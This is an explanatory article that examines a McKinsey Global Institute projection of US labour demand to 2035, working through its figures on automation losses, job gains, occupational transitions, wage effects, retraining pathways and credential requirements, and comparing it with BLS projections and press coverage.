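# McKinsey's projection of US job growth and a changed mix of work by 2035

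## What McKinsey projected for 2035

The central finding of *Workforce in motion* (2026), by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, is that the United States will probably have more jobs in 2035 than it has today, but in a different mix of occupations. The 82-page report, which the McKinsey Global Institute published on 29 September, estimates how artificial intelligence (AI), robots and slower forces such as an ageing population would together change the amount of work that American employers want done.

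In McKinsey's central estimate, automation reduces demand for labour over the decade by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while other forces, such as rising living standards and infrastructure modernisation, add about 41 million. About 11 million workers, or 7 percent of current employees, would need a new occupation. That number could range from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt automation and how much it reduces their need for labour.

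Most of the projected growth is in healthcare, construction and management. The *Fortune* news article *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) reported McKinsey's finding that about 76 percent of the growing jobs cannot be done remotely, because the work is in hospitals, on construction sites or in data centres. Growing jobs are those in occupations for which McKinsey projects higher demand in 2035 than today.

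The projected net gain of 5 million jobs is small relative to current employment. If 11 million workers are 7 percent of the total, the total is about 157 million, and 5 million more jobs would increase it by roughly 3 percent in ten years. McKinsey says "the next decade's challenge is mobility, not scarcity," and emphasizes getting workers from shrinking occupations into growing ones.

### The institute and its parent firm

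The McKinsey Global Institute belongs to McKinsey & Company, a management consultancy. Three of its former directors, Dobbs, Manyika and Woetzel (2015), described it as the firm's "business and research arm" in *How U.S. companies can fill the skills gap*. María Jesús Ramírez, Kweilin Ellingrud, Tanguy Catlin, Diego Castresana and Anna Kortis wrote the 2026 report. Catlin directs the institute and is also a senior partner at McKinsey, so the people who do the research are closely connected to the people who sell the advice.

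McKinsey sells advice on this subject. A client page on its website about *workforce development* lists an earlier institute report on automation, *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, alongside articles on retraining workers. Twelve days after the new report came out, Eric Kutcher, who chairs McKinsey in North America, and Catlin (2026) used it to make recommendations to employers in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*. They wrote that companies should hire for demonstrated skills, drop degree requirements that no law imposes, and build apprenticeships for existing staff. They gave the example of a company that creates its own talent shortage by laying off administrative staff in one division while advertising for project coordinators in another. In *McKinsey*, a column for chief financial officers, Estrada (2026) reported the institute's suggestion that companies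 track how many positions they fill internally and how many employees move into new roles, as well as the money they save through AI.

McKinsey's business interests give some idea of which way an error might lean, though they don't make the numbers wrong. A consultancy has little to offer employers who expect nothing to change or who think the change is beyond anyone's control. A projection of very large but manageable disruption suits its business best, and the institute projected roughly that. It makes sense to check the assumptions against data from people with other interests, starting with government statisticians.

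### Net change and gross change

Suppose a hospital cuts ten billing clerks and hires twelve nurses. The gross changes are the ten jobs lost and the twelve added, and the net change is a gain of two. That net gain doesn't help the clerks, who would need years of training to take the nursing jobs.

The national projection has the same form, with a net gain of about 5 million jobs out of 77 million gross changes. Because the gain is a small difference between two large estimates, it is sensitive to errors in either one. If automation removed 41 million jobs' worth of demand, only 14 percent more than the 36 million in McKinsey's base case (its central set of assumptions), there would be no net gain.

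The 36 million is a gross figure, not a count of people who lose their jobs. An occupation can lose work to software and gain work from new customers in the same decade. If software takes over the work of 20 out of 100 accountants, while clients want enough extra advice to occupy 25, the gross figures are 20 removed and 25 added, yet no accountant has to leave the profession. Ramírez and colleagues expect much of the shift to happen inside occupations in this way, which is why the number of people who must change occupation is less than a third of the 36 million.

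### Jobs that employers want filled and people at work

In the projection, "jobs" means labour demand, which the report's glossary defines as the number of workers employers require, expressed in full-time equivalents. This unit is the total hours of work divided by one full-time worker's hours, so two half-time receptionists count as one. A clinic that wants five full-time nurses has a labour demand of five, even if it can find only four.

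Ramírez and colleagues write that the country is likely to have more jobs available in 2035 "but with fewer workers because the population is aging". The phrase could mean fewer workers than today or only fewer workers than jobs. They do not claim that more people will be employed, and on either reading some of the extra demand may go unmet. Employers could well want more work done than they do now, as projected, while the number of Americans employed grows much less or even falls.

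Unmet demand for workers also doesn't guarantee a job to anyone who wants one. A dismissed shop assistant with no nursing licence can't fill a nursing vacancy at a clinic three states away. McKinsey notes that openings can be plentiful and still leave millions without work if they require skills or credentials the workers lack, or are in places where the workers don't live.

### Occupations and industries

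An occupation is the kind of work a person does, while an industry is the kind of business that employs them. A billing clerk at a hospital has a clerical occupation in the healthcare industry, and a nurse at a car factory has a healthcare occupation in manufacturing.

McKinsey sorts jobs by occupation, using 22 groups that follow the major groups of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) but exclude the military. Its projected growth in healthcare therefore covers nurses, therapists, aides and similar workers, wherever they work. A hospital's billing clerk belongs to office and administrative support, the group with the largest projected losses. Similarly, the construction group includes an electrician on a building site but not the builder's payroll clerk. Much official employment data is sorted by industry instead, so comparisons with McKinsey's groups have to allow for the difference.

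### Displacement and augmentation

When AI takes over an hour of someone's work, McKinsey calls it displacement if the employer needs less labour as a result, and augmentation if the technology supports a worker whom the employer still needs.

Gioino (2026), in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, reported two examples McKinsey used to illustrate the difference. McKinsey expects automation to replace people in standardised tasks such as answering a routine billing question, where anyone can check the answer and a wrong one does little harm. When a patient's medication dose needs adjusting, software may propose the new dose, but a person has to judge it and take responsibility for it.

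The article covered a follow-up study from November 2026 by a sister body, the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, which built on the September projection. The study projected that employers would no longer need people for 36 percent of the automated hours now worked by Asian workers and 41 percent of those worked by Latino workers, with White and Black workers in between. The remaining automated hours, a majority in every group, count as augmentation. This is how McKinsey can project that automation will take over more than half of all US work hours without projecting that half the workforce will lose their jobs. Estrada similarly said that automation could take over roughly 80 percent of current hours in office and administrative support, but that this does not mean that 80 percent of the jobs will disappear.

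Electronic spreadsheets, which came on the market in the late 1970s, had both effects on accounting work. Ramírez and colleagues write that spreadsheets did in seconds what had taken an accounting clerk a day. Clerical jobs that consisted of manual calculation disappeared, but accountants remained, and the BLS expects their occupation to grow faster than average over the next decade.

How much work automation displaces depends on employers' choices as well as the technology, so any projection of it is partly a prediction of those choices. A firm whose staff save an hour a day can use the time to serve more customers, or it can run with a smaller staff.

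### A model output under stated assumptions

A model of this kind calculates its results from assumptions. Suppose an office has 100 clerks, software takes over half of their hours by 2035, and the employer cuts one job for every two jobs' worth of hours taken over. Software then does 50 jobs' worth of work, and the model's output is 25 fewer jobs. That figure is calculated, not observed. If the employer cuts only one job for every five, the output is 10 fewer jobs, and the arithmetic is just as correct. Readers therefore need other evidence to judge which assumption about employers is closer to the truth.

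In a footnote to the sentence on the 11 million workers, Ramírez and colleagues describe the estimates as "model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not measurements of observed change". The figure varies widely with those assumptions, from 6 million to 16 million. That range covers McKinsey's own scenarios for automation and is not a margin of error like those reported in polls, and the true figure could fall outside it.

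McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* shows how much expectations can differ from reported outcomes after only a year. In the underlying survey, 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce the number of people their organisations employed. A year later, 14 percent reported a reduction. Two-thirds of the 2026 respondents saw little or no change in total employment because of AI, yet 39 percent expected cuts over the following year. Unlike the 14 percent, which is a report of past reductions, the projection's figures for 2035 are all forecasts. But the survey can't show that they are too high or too low, because the expectations it recorded are managers' guesses and not a model's output.

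### What the headlines made of it

McKinsey's figures compare 2035 with today, so they can't show that AI itself creates the additional jobs. That would require comparing the United States in 2035 with AI to the same country in the same year without it. The 41 million jobs on the positive side include those that come from an older population, which will need care with or without further advances in AI. AI does account for part of the total. Ramírez and colleagues count work in the businesses that supply and build AI, and they expect new kinds of jobs that nobody can yet name. If AI makes the country richer, it will also account for some of the spending that follows. But a large part of the 41 million would arrive anyway.

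Several headlines credited AI with the job growth. Gioino's October article was headlined "AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says", but its opening sentence said that automation would cut demand for 36 million jobs and "growth elsewhere" would create the 41 million. The headline on Kutcher and Catlin's commentary also said AI would create more jobs than automation displaces, though in the text they claim only that the economy will have more jobs by 2035 than today. Editors usually write headlines, so Kutcher and Catlin may not have chosen the wording. They did, however, write that the country "will have" more jobs available, where the report, which Catlin co-wrote, says it "is likely to have" them.

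Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), published the day the report was released, led with AI pushing 11 million Americans into new careers and left the net gain out of its headline. Someone who read only that story would have come away with nearly the opposite impression from someone who read only *Fortune*'s. In Indonesia, Republika's *Versi McKinsey, Ini Pekerjaan Paling Banyak Buka Lowongan di AS* (2026) said in its summary line that AI does not erase jobs but moves opportunity to new skills. The point about skills is close to what McKinsey meant, but the claim that AI does not erase jobs is hard to reconcile with 36 million jobs' worth of lost demand.

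Estrada followed the report most closely, attributing the 41 million to economic growth, "including growth in AI-related industries and services", and writing that the country "could" have more jobs in 2035.

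## How the model arrives at a net gain of jobs

McKinsey's calculation starts with the activities that make up each job. A receptionist, for example, spends some hours each week on the phone, some greeting visitors and some keeping the calendar. Software might take over nearly all of one activity and almost none of another. According to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026), researchers on the November study of economic mobility mapped work activities across about 900 occupations, then compared labour demand in 2025 with projected demand in 2035. They used data from the BLS, the American Community Survey (the Census Bureau's yearly household survey) and the institute's earlier research.

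The losses then amount to a product of three numbers:

jobs lost = current jobs × share of hours automated × share of automated hours displaced

For the whole country, this is roughly 170 million × 55 percent × 38 percent, or about 36 million. McKinsey subtracts that from the about 41 million jobs that other forces add to get the net gain. The count of current jobs is a measurement, while the two percentages and the 41 million are forecasts.

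### How many hours employers automate

Estrada reported that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade. This is a forecast of automation adoption, meaning the hours in which employers will have AI or robots doing the work.

Ten months earlier, the institute had published a very similar percentage in *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that technology already demonstrated could, in theory, automate activities that take up about 57 percent of US work hours. On its website, the institute explains that this estimate covers what machines could do, that it does not predict how many jobs will be lost, and that adoption may take decades. If a warehouse could use a robot for sorting but hasn't bought one, that work counts toward the 57 percent, but it counts toward the 2035 figure only if a robot is doing it by then.

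Together, the two percentages imply fast adoption. By 2035 employers would have automated nearly as many hours as the technology of 2025 could have automated if cost, law and habit were no obstacle. That is hard to reconcile with "decades", but not impossible, because the technology keeps improving and employers could reach that level without using everything on the market. Robots may well lag behind software because, as EconoTimes noted, the capital and infrastructure they need may slow their adoption.

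### From automated hours to 36 million jobs

McKinsey expects employers to need less labour for only a minority of the automated hours. Gioino reported that automation could reduce current work hours by an average of 21 percent by 2035. The November study gives displaced shares of 36 to 41 percent of automated hours, so the 21 percent reduction implies that employers automate between 51 percent (21 / 0.41) and 58 percent (21 / 0.36) of all hours. Both figures are consistent with "more than half", and 55 percent is a reasonable middle value.

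To turn hours into jobs, McKinsey needs a total to apply the 21 percent to. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts total employment in 2024 at 170.0 million jobs, and 21 percent of that is 35.7 million, which rounds to McKinsey's 36 million. The same base fits the 11 million workers who would need a new occupation. They are 6.5 percent of 170 million, close enough to the "about 7 percent" that Ramírez and colleagues give. (Dividing 11 million by exactly 7 percent gives a total of 157 million, but both of those numbers are rounded.)

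The fit suggests that McKinsey treats a loss of 21 percent of hours as a loss of 21 percent of jobs. However, McKinsey expresses labour demand in full-time equivalents, whereas the BLS total counts a part-time job as a whole job. A strict conversion would start from fewer than 170 million full-time equivalents and give a loss of fewer than 36 million. McKinsey seems to have used the average job as its unit, which makes little difference to the projection as long as it counts the added jobs in the same way.

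A much bigger uncertainty is the share of automated hours that employers stop paying people for. At 55 percent adoption, machines take over about 94 million jobs' worth of hours. McKinsey counts 36 million of those as displaced and the other 58 million as augmented. According to EconoTimes, McKinsey sees the freed time going to "higher productivity, new activities or other mechanisms that absorb freed capacity". If employers also cut labour for just 9 percent of the augmented hours, losses would reach 41 million, erasing the net gain. The projected gain is based on employers displacing about 38 percent of the hours they automate, and it would disappear at 44 percent.

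Nobody has a good measurement of that share for 2035, and evidence from the first years of AI adoption is thin. McKinsey's survey found fewer AI-related staff cuts than respondents had expected, which gives some support to a low displacement share. But it counted organisations, not hours, and a firm that hasn't cut staff a year after buying software may still do so later. Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, told *Fortune* in a statement that displacement doesn't vary significantly between cognitive and physical work. If so, the later arrival of robots than software would affect when jobs are lost more than what share of automated work leads to job losses.

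Another difficulty with the 58 million is that some growth in demand may be counted twice. Suppose software saves a financial adviser ten hours a week and her firm keeps her on. If clients want more advice, she can provide it in those hours, and the firm doesn't need to hire anyone. A model that used this growth in demand both to fill her time and to create a new job would count it twice. Whether this affects the projection depends on how McKinsey separates the two. The problem doesn't arise when freed time goes into doing the work better, as some of it presumably will, with longer appointments or more careful checks.

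### Where the 41 million jobs come from

Ramírez and colleagues put the total at "more than 40 million" and attribute it to three forces. An older population and rising living standards increase demand for jobs in what they call the "human economy", which are often harder to automate and which employers already struggle, or may soon struggle, to fill. The AI boom and the need to modernise infrastructure add work in the "physical economy" and the "tech economy". They also expect AI to create new kinds of jobs, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

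Secondary accounts of the report attribute about 18 million jobs to rising living standards, 8 million to ageing and between 0.5 million and 2 million to new occupations. These figures are less certain than the total of 41 million because they are second-hand. If they are right, the human economy supplies 26 million jobs, or nearly two thirds of the total. Infrastructure and the AI supply chain would have to account for most or all of the 13 million to 14.5 million left after subtracting new occupations as well, but the split between them is unconfirmed.

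The effect of ageing is the easiest of these to predict. Everyone who will be 80 in 2035 is about 71 now, so the number of older Americans in 2035 is fairly well known, even if the amount of paid care each will receive is not. The 18 million jobs from rising living standards depend on how fast incomes grow and what people do with the money. A family with more to spend might eat out more often, which employs cooks and waiters, or buy more software subscriptions, which adds few jobs. If rising living standards produced 13 million jobs instead of 18 million, there would be no net gain.

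The projected net gain depends mostly on more demand for occupations that already exist, rather than on new ones that nobody can name yet. Even if the new occupations account for 2 million jobs, leaving them out would still leave a net gain of 3 million instead of 5 million.

### Why 11 million workers leave and not 36 million

McKinsey offsets job losses against gains within each occupation before it counts anyone as having to move. A footnote in *生成式AI和美国工作的未来* (2023), a copy of an earlier McKinsey report on generative AI and American work posted under a Chinese title, defines job transitions as jobs in occupations with a net decline. The 2026 glossary is consistent with this, defining a transitioning worker as someone who changes occupations after demand for their current one declines.

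For each occupation, the model takes the jobs lost to automation and subtracts the jobs gained from other forces. If the result is positive, that many workers have to leave the occupation; otherwise, no one does. Adding up the results for all the shrinking occupations gives about 11 million workers.

Growth in the same occupation offsets about 25 million of the 36 million lost jobs. Subtracting those 25 million from both the lost jobs and the 41 million added jobs leaves a net loss of about 11 million jobs in shrinking occupations and a net gain of about 16 million in growing ones. The difference is the overall net gain of 5 million.

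Automation can still affect people among the 25 million, because the comparison is between national totals for each occupation. A bookkeeper who loses her job in Ohio while a firm in Texas hires a bookkeeper doesn't appear among the 11 million, although she may have to move, accept lower pay or spend months looking for work. If McKinsey still uses the 2023 definition, the 11 million is a count of jobs rather than people, so it can also overstate how many people have to change careers. An employer that shrinks its clerical staff by not replacing retirees adds to the total without forcing anyone into a new career.

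Most of the 11 million would have to move into a different occupational group. Kutcher and Catlin put the average at 770,000 a year, or 7.7 million over the decade. The remaining 3.3 million or so would change occupation within their current group, as when a data-entry clerk becomes a different kind of office worker.

### An invented occupation of 1,000 workers

A hypothetical occupation, benefits clerk, has 1,000 full-time workers. They spend 40 percent of their hours entering data, 30 percent answering routine enquiries and 30 percent settling disputed cases.

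In the base case, software does three quarters of the data entry, 60 percent of the enquiries and a fifth of the work on disputes by 2035. Those hours equal 300, 180 and 60 jobs, or 540 in total. Employers then cut labour for half of the automated data entry and a third of the automated enquiries, but none for the disputes, because someone still has to answer for the decision. The occupation loses 150 plus 60 jobs, or 210, which is 21 percent of its jobs and matches McKinsey's national figure.

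Over the same ten years, an ageing population files enough additional claims to require 150 more clerks. This growth offsets 150 of the 210 losses, leaving 940 jobs at the end of the decade and 60 clerks who need another occupation.

If employers adopt the software faster, so that it does 90 percent of the data entry, 80 percent of the enquiries and 30 percent of the work on disputes, it takes on 690 jobs' worth of hours. If employers displace the same proportions as before, they cut 260 jobs. Claims grow no faster than before, so 110 clerks have to leave.

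| | Base case | Faster adoption | Base adoption, fewer cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours automated, in jobs | 540 | 690 | 540 |
| Jobs lost to automation | 210 | 260 | 130 |
| Jobs added by growth | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Jobs in 2035 | 940 | 890 | 1,020 |
| Clerks who need a new occupation | 60 | 110 | 0 |

The number of clerks who must leave rises by 83 percent, although automation takes over only 28 percent more hours. This is because growth in claims can offset only 150 lost jobs, and each job lost beyond that means another clerk must leave.

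In the last column, employers adopt software at the same rate as in the base case but use more of the saved time for other work. They cut labour for only a third of the automated data entry and a sixth of the automated enquiries. Automation then removes 130 jobs, fewer than growth adds, so the occupation expands and every clerk can stay.

### What moves the range from 6 million to 16 million

McKinsey's range depends on two factors, the speed of adoption and its effect on labour demand, which correspond to the middle and last columns of the table.

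The timing of adoption alone can make a large difference to McKinsey's estimates. *Skills reset for the AI age* compares the exposure of different skills to automation under a midpoint scenario and an early-adoption scenario. A skill a quarter of the way up the ranking has an exposure of about 23 percent in the midpoint scenario and 43 percent in the early one. Three quarters of the way up, the figures are about 33 and 59 percent. Early adoption thus nearly doubles the exposure of typical skills. The range for transitioning workers is proportionally even wider, with the highest estimate more than two and a half times the lowest.

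The high end of this range would eliminate the net gain if other forces add 41 million jobs regardless of automation. Each additional worker who must leave an occupation requires at least one additional job loss there, so an increase from 11 million to 16 million such workers means that automation removes at least 5 million more jobs. Total losses would then be at least 41 million, and the net gain would be zero or negative. At the low end, with 6 million workers having to leave their occupations, losses would be at most 31 million and the net gain at least 10 million.

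McKinsey's projection of more jobs in 2035 holds across its own range of estimates only if the jobs added increase along with the jobs lost. They might, because faster automation could lower prices and raise incomes, which would increase spending on other things. McKinsey could also have built its model so that the total stays the same.

### Whether McKinsey took the total from government projections

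According to at least one secondary account, McKinsey anchors total employment growth to BLS projections, but this is unconfirmed. Ramírez and colleagues refer readers to a technical appendix for details of their method, and such an adjustment would normally appear there.

If McKinsey anchored its projection to the BLS employment total for the mid-2030s, it would start with that total, subtract the jobs it expects automation to remove, and scale the job additions to bring employment back to the total. The 41 million added jobs would then be the 36 million lost plus a net gain of 5 million set in advance. If McKinsey raised its estimate of losses to 45 million, additions would rise to 50 million and the net gain would stay the same. The net gain would therefore be an assumption taken from the BLS, and McKinsey's own contribution would be the mix of occupations.

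The two projections are close. The BLS projects growth from 170.0 million jobs in 2024 to 175.2 million in 2034, a gain of 5.2 million or 3.1 percent. McKinsey projects a gain of about 5 million on what appears to be the same base. The November study allows a slightly finer comparison. It projected that work hours would grow from 2025 to 2035 by 3.4 percent for White workers, 2.1 percent for Black workers, 1.4 percent for Latino workers and 5.8 percent for Asian workers. Weighting these by each group's approximate share of the workforce gives overall growth of about 3 percent. Two teams could arrive at such similar figures independently, but it would be something of a coincidence, because McKinsey's net gain is the difference between two numbers around eight times as large.

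On the other hand, Ramírez and colleagues attribute job growth to ageing, living standards, infrastructure and AI, which sounds like an estimate built up from its parts. Their remark that there will be more jobs "but with fewer workers" is also hard to reconcile with McKinsey simply adopting the employment total projected by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The BLS calls the labour force outlook the most important outside input to its projections of the economy. It projects the labour force by multiplying the expected population of each age, sex, race and ethnic group by the share expected to work or look for work. Its employment total is therefore closely linked to the number of people available. If McKinsey had simply used that total as its labour demand, it would have little reason to expect a national shortage of workers.

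The near match makes some form of anchoring more likely than not, but doesn't prove it. The best test would be to compare the net gain across McKinsey's scenarios. If it stays at about 5 million when the number of transitioning workers rises from 6 million to 16 million, the total is an input. If it changes by 10 million or more, as it would with growth held fixed, the total is a real but very uncertain estimate. In both cases, the projected mix of occupations is more informative than the projected total.

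### More jobs with fewer workers

If there are more jobs but fewer workers, some jobs will stay unfilled, and those jobs may disappear. Suppose a nursing home with 100 beds needs 50 aides but can hire only 40. It can raise pay and draw aides from other employers, who will then be short themselves. It can buy equipment that lets each aide look after more people. Or it can close 20 beds so that it needs only 40 aides, which eliminates the ten unfilled jobs without anyone losing or gaining a job.

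Demand for workers also depends on pay. A nursing home may want 50 aides at today's wage but only 45 if it has to pay 20% more to attract them. Any forecast of labour demand for 2035 therefore includes an assumption about wages, even if the assumption is unstated. If a shortage pushes wages up, employers will want to fill fewer jobs.

The totals for the two years may also not be comparable. The base of about 170 million seems to be a count of jobs that people hold today, while McKinsey's total for 2035 is labour demand, which includes posts that employers fail to fill. If only the 2035 total includes unfilled posts, they could account for some of the 5 million increase.

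An increase of 5 million would bring labour demand to about 175 million jobs. If employers filled 97 percent of them, the number of filled jobs in 2035 would be about 170 million, the same as now.

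## Which occupations grow, which shrink and who has to move

Ramírez and colleagues expect job growth mainly in healthcare, construction and management, and most of the losses in office and administrative support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics. The BLS classification splits healthcare into two of the 22 groups, one for practitioners and technicians, such as nurses, and one for support workers, such as home health aides. The two differ widely in pay and training.

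### How large the gains and losses are

The direction of change in each group is clearer than its size. One secondary account puts the combined gain in healthcare and construction at about 5 million jobs. That figure is unconfirmed, and it equals the projected net gain for the whole country, so the account's writer may have confused the two.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Utilities fastest job growth, private healthcare and social assistance most new jobs* (2026) projects that private healthcare and social assistance will gain just over 2.2 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. That figure covers a private industry rather than an occupation, so it includes hospital clerks but excludes nurses in public hospitals. If McKinsey's healthcare gain were about the same, construction would have to add nearly 3 million jobs to reach the 5 million total. The construction industry now employs roughly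 8 million people, so it would have to grow by about a third in ten years. McKinsey may expect far more care work than the BLS does, or the 5 million may be a gross figure that doesn't subtract jobs lost to automation.

Kutcher and Catlin's figure of 7.7 million workers leaving their occupational group gives another way to estimate the totals. If McKinsey offsets losses against gains within a group, as it does within an occupation, the shrinking groups lose about 7.7 million jobs in total. The growing groups must then gain about 12.7 million for a net national gain of 5 million. A gain of 5 million in healthcare and construction would be only about 40 percent of that growth, with the rest in management and the other growing groups. That would mean either that the figure for healthcare and construction is too low or that growth is more widely spread than McKinsey's summary suggests.

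### Hours automated and jobs lost in each group

Automation could take over about 80 percent of hours in office and administrative support. Health professionals are at the low end, with about 26 percent according to secondary accounts of the report. Like the national figures, these percentages do not measure job losses.

If each group starts with 100 workers and employers displace 38 percent of the automated hours, the approximate national average, office support loses 30 jobs and the health professions lose 10. If growing demand then adds 10 office jobs and 20 health jobs (both invented figures), the office group ends the decade with 80 workers and the health group with 110, even though software has automated a quarter of the health group's hours.

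The national average is probably too low for office work, which includes many of the standardised tasks where McKinsey expects automation to replace people. If employers displaced half of the automated office hours, the loss before growth would be 40 jobs instead of 30.

Management and law are different because they depend on judgement, coordination and accountability. Estrada reported that McKinsey expects AI to help people in these fields more often than it replaces them, and to give them new duties such as checking AI-generated work and redesigning how teams operate. Even people who never change jobs will need training for some of those duties.

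Ramírez and colleagues expect changes in tasks to affect far more people than job loss. More than 70 percent of workers could spend over 15 percent of their time, or six hours of a 40-hour week, on new tasks. That is about ten times the share who would need a new occupation. Many of their current skills should remain useful, since the McKinsey Global Institute estimates that more than 70 percent of today's skills apply to both automatable and non-automatable work.

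Ramírez and colleagues write that employers' demand for AI fluency has already grown elevenfold since 2022, and demand for adaptability fivefold. Multiples like these can describe small numbers. If one job advert in 1,000 asked for AI fluency in 2022, an elevenfold increase would raise that to 11 in 1,000.

### Higher average pay and low-paid care work

McKinsey divides jobs into fifths by wage. About 60 percent of growing employment is in the top two fifths, which contain about 40 percent of all jobs. More than 70 percent of declining employment is in the bottom two. Ramírez and colleagues therefore say that growing jobs could pay more on average, though they would also require more skills.

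Kutcher and Catlin, however, write that 92 percent of healthcare support jobs are in the bottom two fifths. Both statements can be true because support workers are only part of healthcare, and healthcare is only part of the growth. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market shifts toward healthcare and skilled-trades shortages* gives official median earnings for 2024. Nurse practitioners earned $129,210 and registered nurses $93,600, while the median for home health and personal care aides was only $34,900. If a hospital system hires three nurses and two aides, 60 percent of its new jobs are near the top of the wage scale and 40 percent are near the bottom.

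Government projections show the same mixture. According to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026), the BLS expects home health and personal care aides to gain 847,300 jobs by 2035, about 14 percent of its projected national gain. It also expects registered nurses and health services managers to be among the occupations adding the most jobs. If McKinsey's mix is similar, the aides would easily fit within the 40 percent of growing employment outside the top two fifths.

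The average matters less to a worker who can't get the better-paid jobs. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *who makes up the labor force*, 32.5 million people worked in 2024 in the ten most common occupations, most of which are low-wage service jobs. The ten include retail salespeople and home health and personal care aides. A shop assistant who can't spend years on a nursing degree may just move from one of the country's largest low-paid occupations to another. A shortage of aides could raise their pay, but today's wage fifths can't show whether it will.

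Richard Florida, an urbanist who had no part in McKinsey's research, was more optimistic in an interview with Gioino. He expected displaced service workers to find jobs in "wellness", from fitness to dermatology, and some existing service jobs to become much better paid. He may be right about some of these jobs, but a Pilates instructor's income depends on clients with money to spare, and the article included no estimate of how many there would be.

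Gioino reported that lower-wage workers are also 7.6 times as likely as higher-wage workers to need a new occupation. If this compares the bottom two fifths with the top two, and the bottom two account for 70 percent of those who must move, then the top two account for about 9 percent and the middle fifth for about 21 percent.

### Direct, winding and unpaved pathways

McKinsey calls a possible move from one occupation to another a pathway, and grades it on four conditions:

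- whether there is demand for workers in the new occupation
- how many of the required skills the worker already has
- whether the worker's pay holds up
- how long it takes to get any credential the law requires

A direct pathway leads to a growing occupation with little retraining and no loss of income. On a winding pathway, the worker has to learn more new skills or accept a pay cut. An unpaved pathway involves large skill gaps, lower wages or a need for more credentials. Both of the harder pathways can involve lower pay, so they must differ partly in degree.

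Neely (2026) wrote in *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, citing a newsletter's summary of the report, that a direct pathway takes less than six months of training and a winding one up to two years. By the same account, 14 percent of the 11 million transitioning workers (about 1.5 million) have a direct pathway, 41 percent (about 4.5 million) a winding one and 45 percent (about 5 million) an unpaved one.

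Ramírez and colleagues say that every transitioning worker has a route into growing work, but that barriers can block any route in practice. For example, a 58-year-old typist could in principle go to nursing school, but may not be able to become a nurse in practice.

Better-paid workers can change occupations more easily. In the follow-up study that Gioino covered in November, about 10 percent of transitioning workers who earned less than $38,000 a year had a direct pathway, compared with almost 40 percent of those in the top wage bracket. Skills and credentials must account for most of the difference. Larger pay cuts don't explain it, because low-paid workers have less pay to lose and most growing jobs pay more.

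The grades also don't show how many people can use a pathway. Suppose a company has ten administrative assistants whose work is disappearing and needs two more project coordinators. All ten may have a good pathway to the new job, but at least eight won't get it, and outside applicants and new graduates will also compete for the two places. McKinsey's condition on demand is about whether the destination occupation is growing, not whether it has room for everyone whose best pathway leads there.

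### Three possible moves

Kutcher and Catlin described three moves in detail, without saying how McKinsey grades them.

| Move | Skill overlap | Effect on pay | Credentials | What the worker must learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant to project manager | 58 percent | Substantial gain | Many employers want a bachelor's degree and a professional certification | Scheduling methods, forecasting, quality management, business development |
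| Dishwasher to home health aide | 20 percent | Little room for improvement | A month of instruction; many employers prefer a longer nursing assistant credential | Patient assistance, checking vital signs |
| Packager to production fabricator | 52 percent | Meaningful raise | None | Mechanical assembly, drilling, fine motor skills, advanced quality control |

An administrative assistant already plans, schedules, coordinates, documents decisions and deals with the people a project affects. Kutcher and Catlin say these tasks make up about 58 percent of a project manager's work. The main obstacle to becoming one is the degree, which could take several years and thousands of dollars to earn. A dishwasher has only a fifth of the skills a home health aide needs, but could meet the formal requirement in about a month.

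That month still has a cost, and the job at the end of it is likely to be low-paid. Kutcher and Catlin point out that a worker with modest savings or a child to care for may reasonably turn down training that would pay off over ten years, because they would first have to go months without wages. A worker on $35,000 a year who trains full-time for six months gives up $17,500. If the new job pays $5,000 a year more, it takes three and a half years to earn that back, even if the course is free.

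The packager seems to have the best prospects of the three. The move pays more, about half the skills carry over (lifting, quality control and operating equipment such as forklifts) and it requires no credential. The training is mostly on particular machines, which a fabricator can often learn on the job.

The three overlap percentages may not measure the same thing. Ramírez and colleagues define skill overlap as the share of the new job's required skills that a worker already has. Kutcher and Catlin's dishwasher figure follows that definition, but they describe the 58 percent as a share of a project manager's tasks and the 52 percent as the share of a packager's own skills that would transfer. If five of a packager's ten skills transfer to a fabrication job that requires 25, the transferable share is 50 percent, but the packager has only 20 percent of the skills the job requires. Kutcher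 and Catlin were writing for a general audience and may have worded the same measure loosely.

### Credentials required by law and preferred by employers

About 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. The law requires it in 38 percent of growing jobs, mainly where safety and public trust are at stake. In another 47 percent, the employer prefers a degree, a certificate or experience under a particular job title. Both figures are shares of all growing jobs, since they add up to 85, though Estrada's wording could be read as making them shares of the 85 percent. Employer preference therefore accounts for 55 percent of the jobs that require a credential (47 / 85), somewhat more than the "nearly half" that Kutcher and Catlin wrote.

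McKinsey wants employers to drop credential requirements that the law doesn't impose. If all employers did, the share of growing jobs open to people without a credential would rise from 15 to 62 percent. The idea predates this projection; McKinsey's *Understanding how American workers progress to higher-wage jobs* describes a research effort, begun in 2019, to help employers look beyond degrees when they hire.

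Firms that have dropped degree requirements have mostly seen disappointing results. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024), in *Skills-Based Hiring*, a study from the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, examined what happened after large employers removed the requirements from particular roles. The share of hires into those roles without a bachelor's degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points on average. Across the whole economy, the change affected fewer than one in 700 hires in a year. About 45 percent of the firms changed their job adverts but hired largely the same kinds of people as before.

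If growing occupations in McKinsey's projection gain about 16 million jobs on balance, employers will prefer but not legally need a credential in about 7.5 million of them. A similar increase of 3.5 percentage points would open about 260,000 of those jobs to workers without degrees, compared with 11 million workers who need a new occupation. This is only a rough indication of scale, because some of the preferences are for certificates or job titles instead of degrees.

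Some firms did better than the average. More than a third of those that Sigelman and his co-authors studied made a real change and hired noticeably more people without degrees. Removing a degree requirement from an advert is easy, but a manager with 200 applications can still sort them by degree in minutes, whereas giving each applicant a practical test takes staff time. Kutcher and Catlin recommend practical assessments and apprenticeships as well as dropping degree requirements, and the 2024 findings suggest that these additional steps matter more than the wording of the advert.

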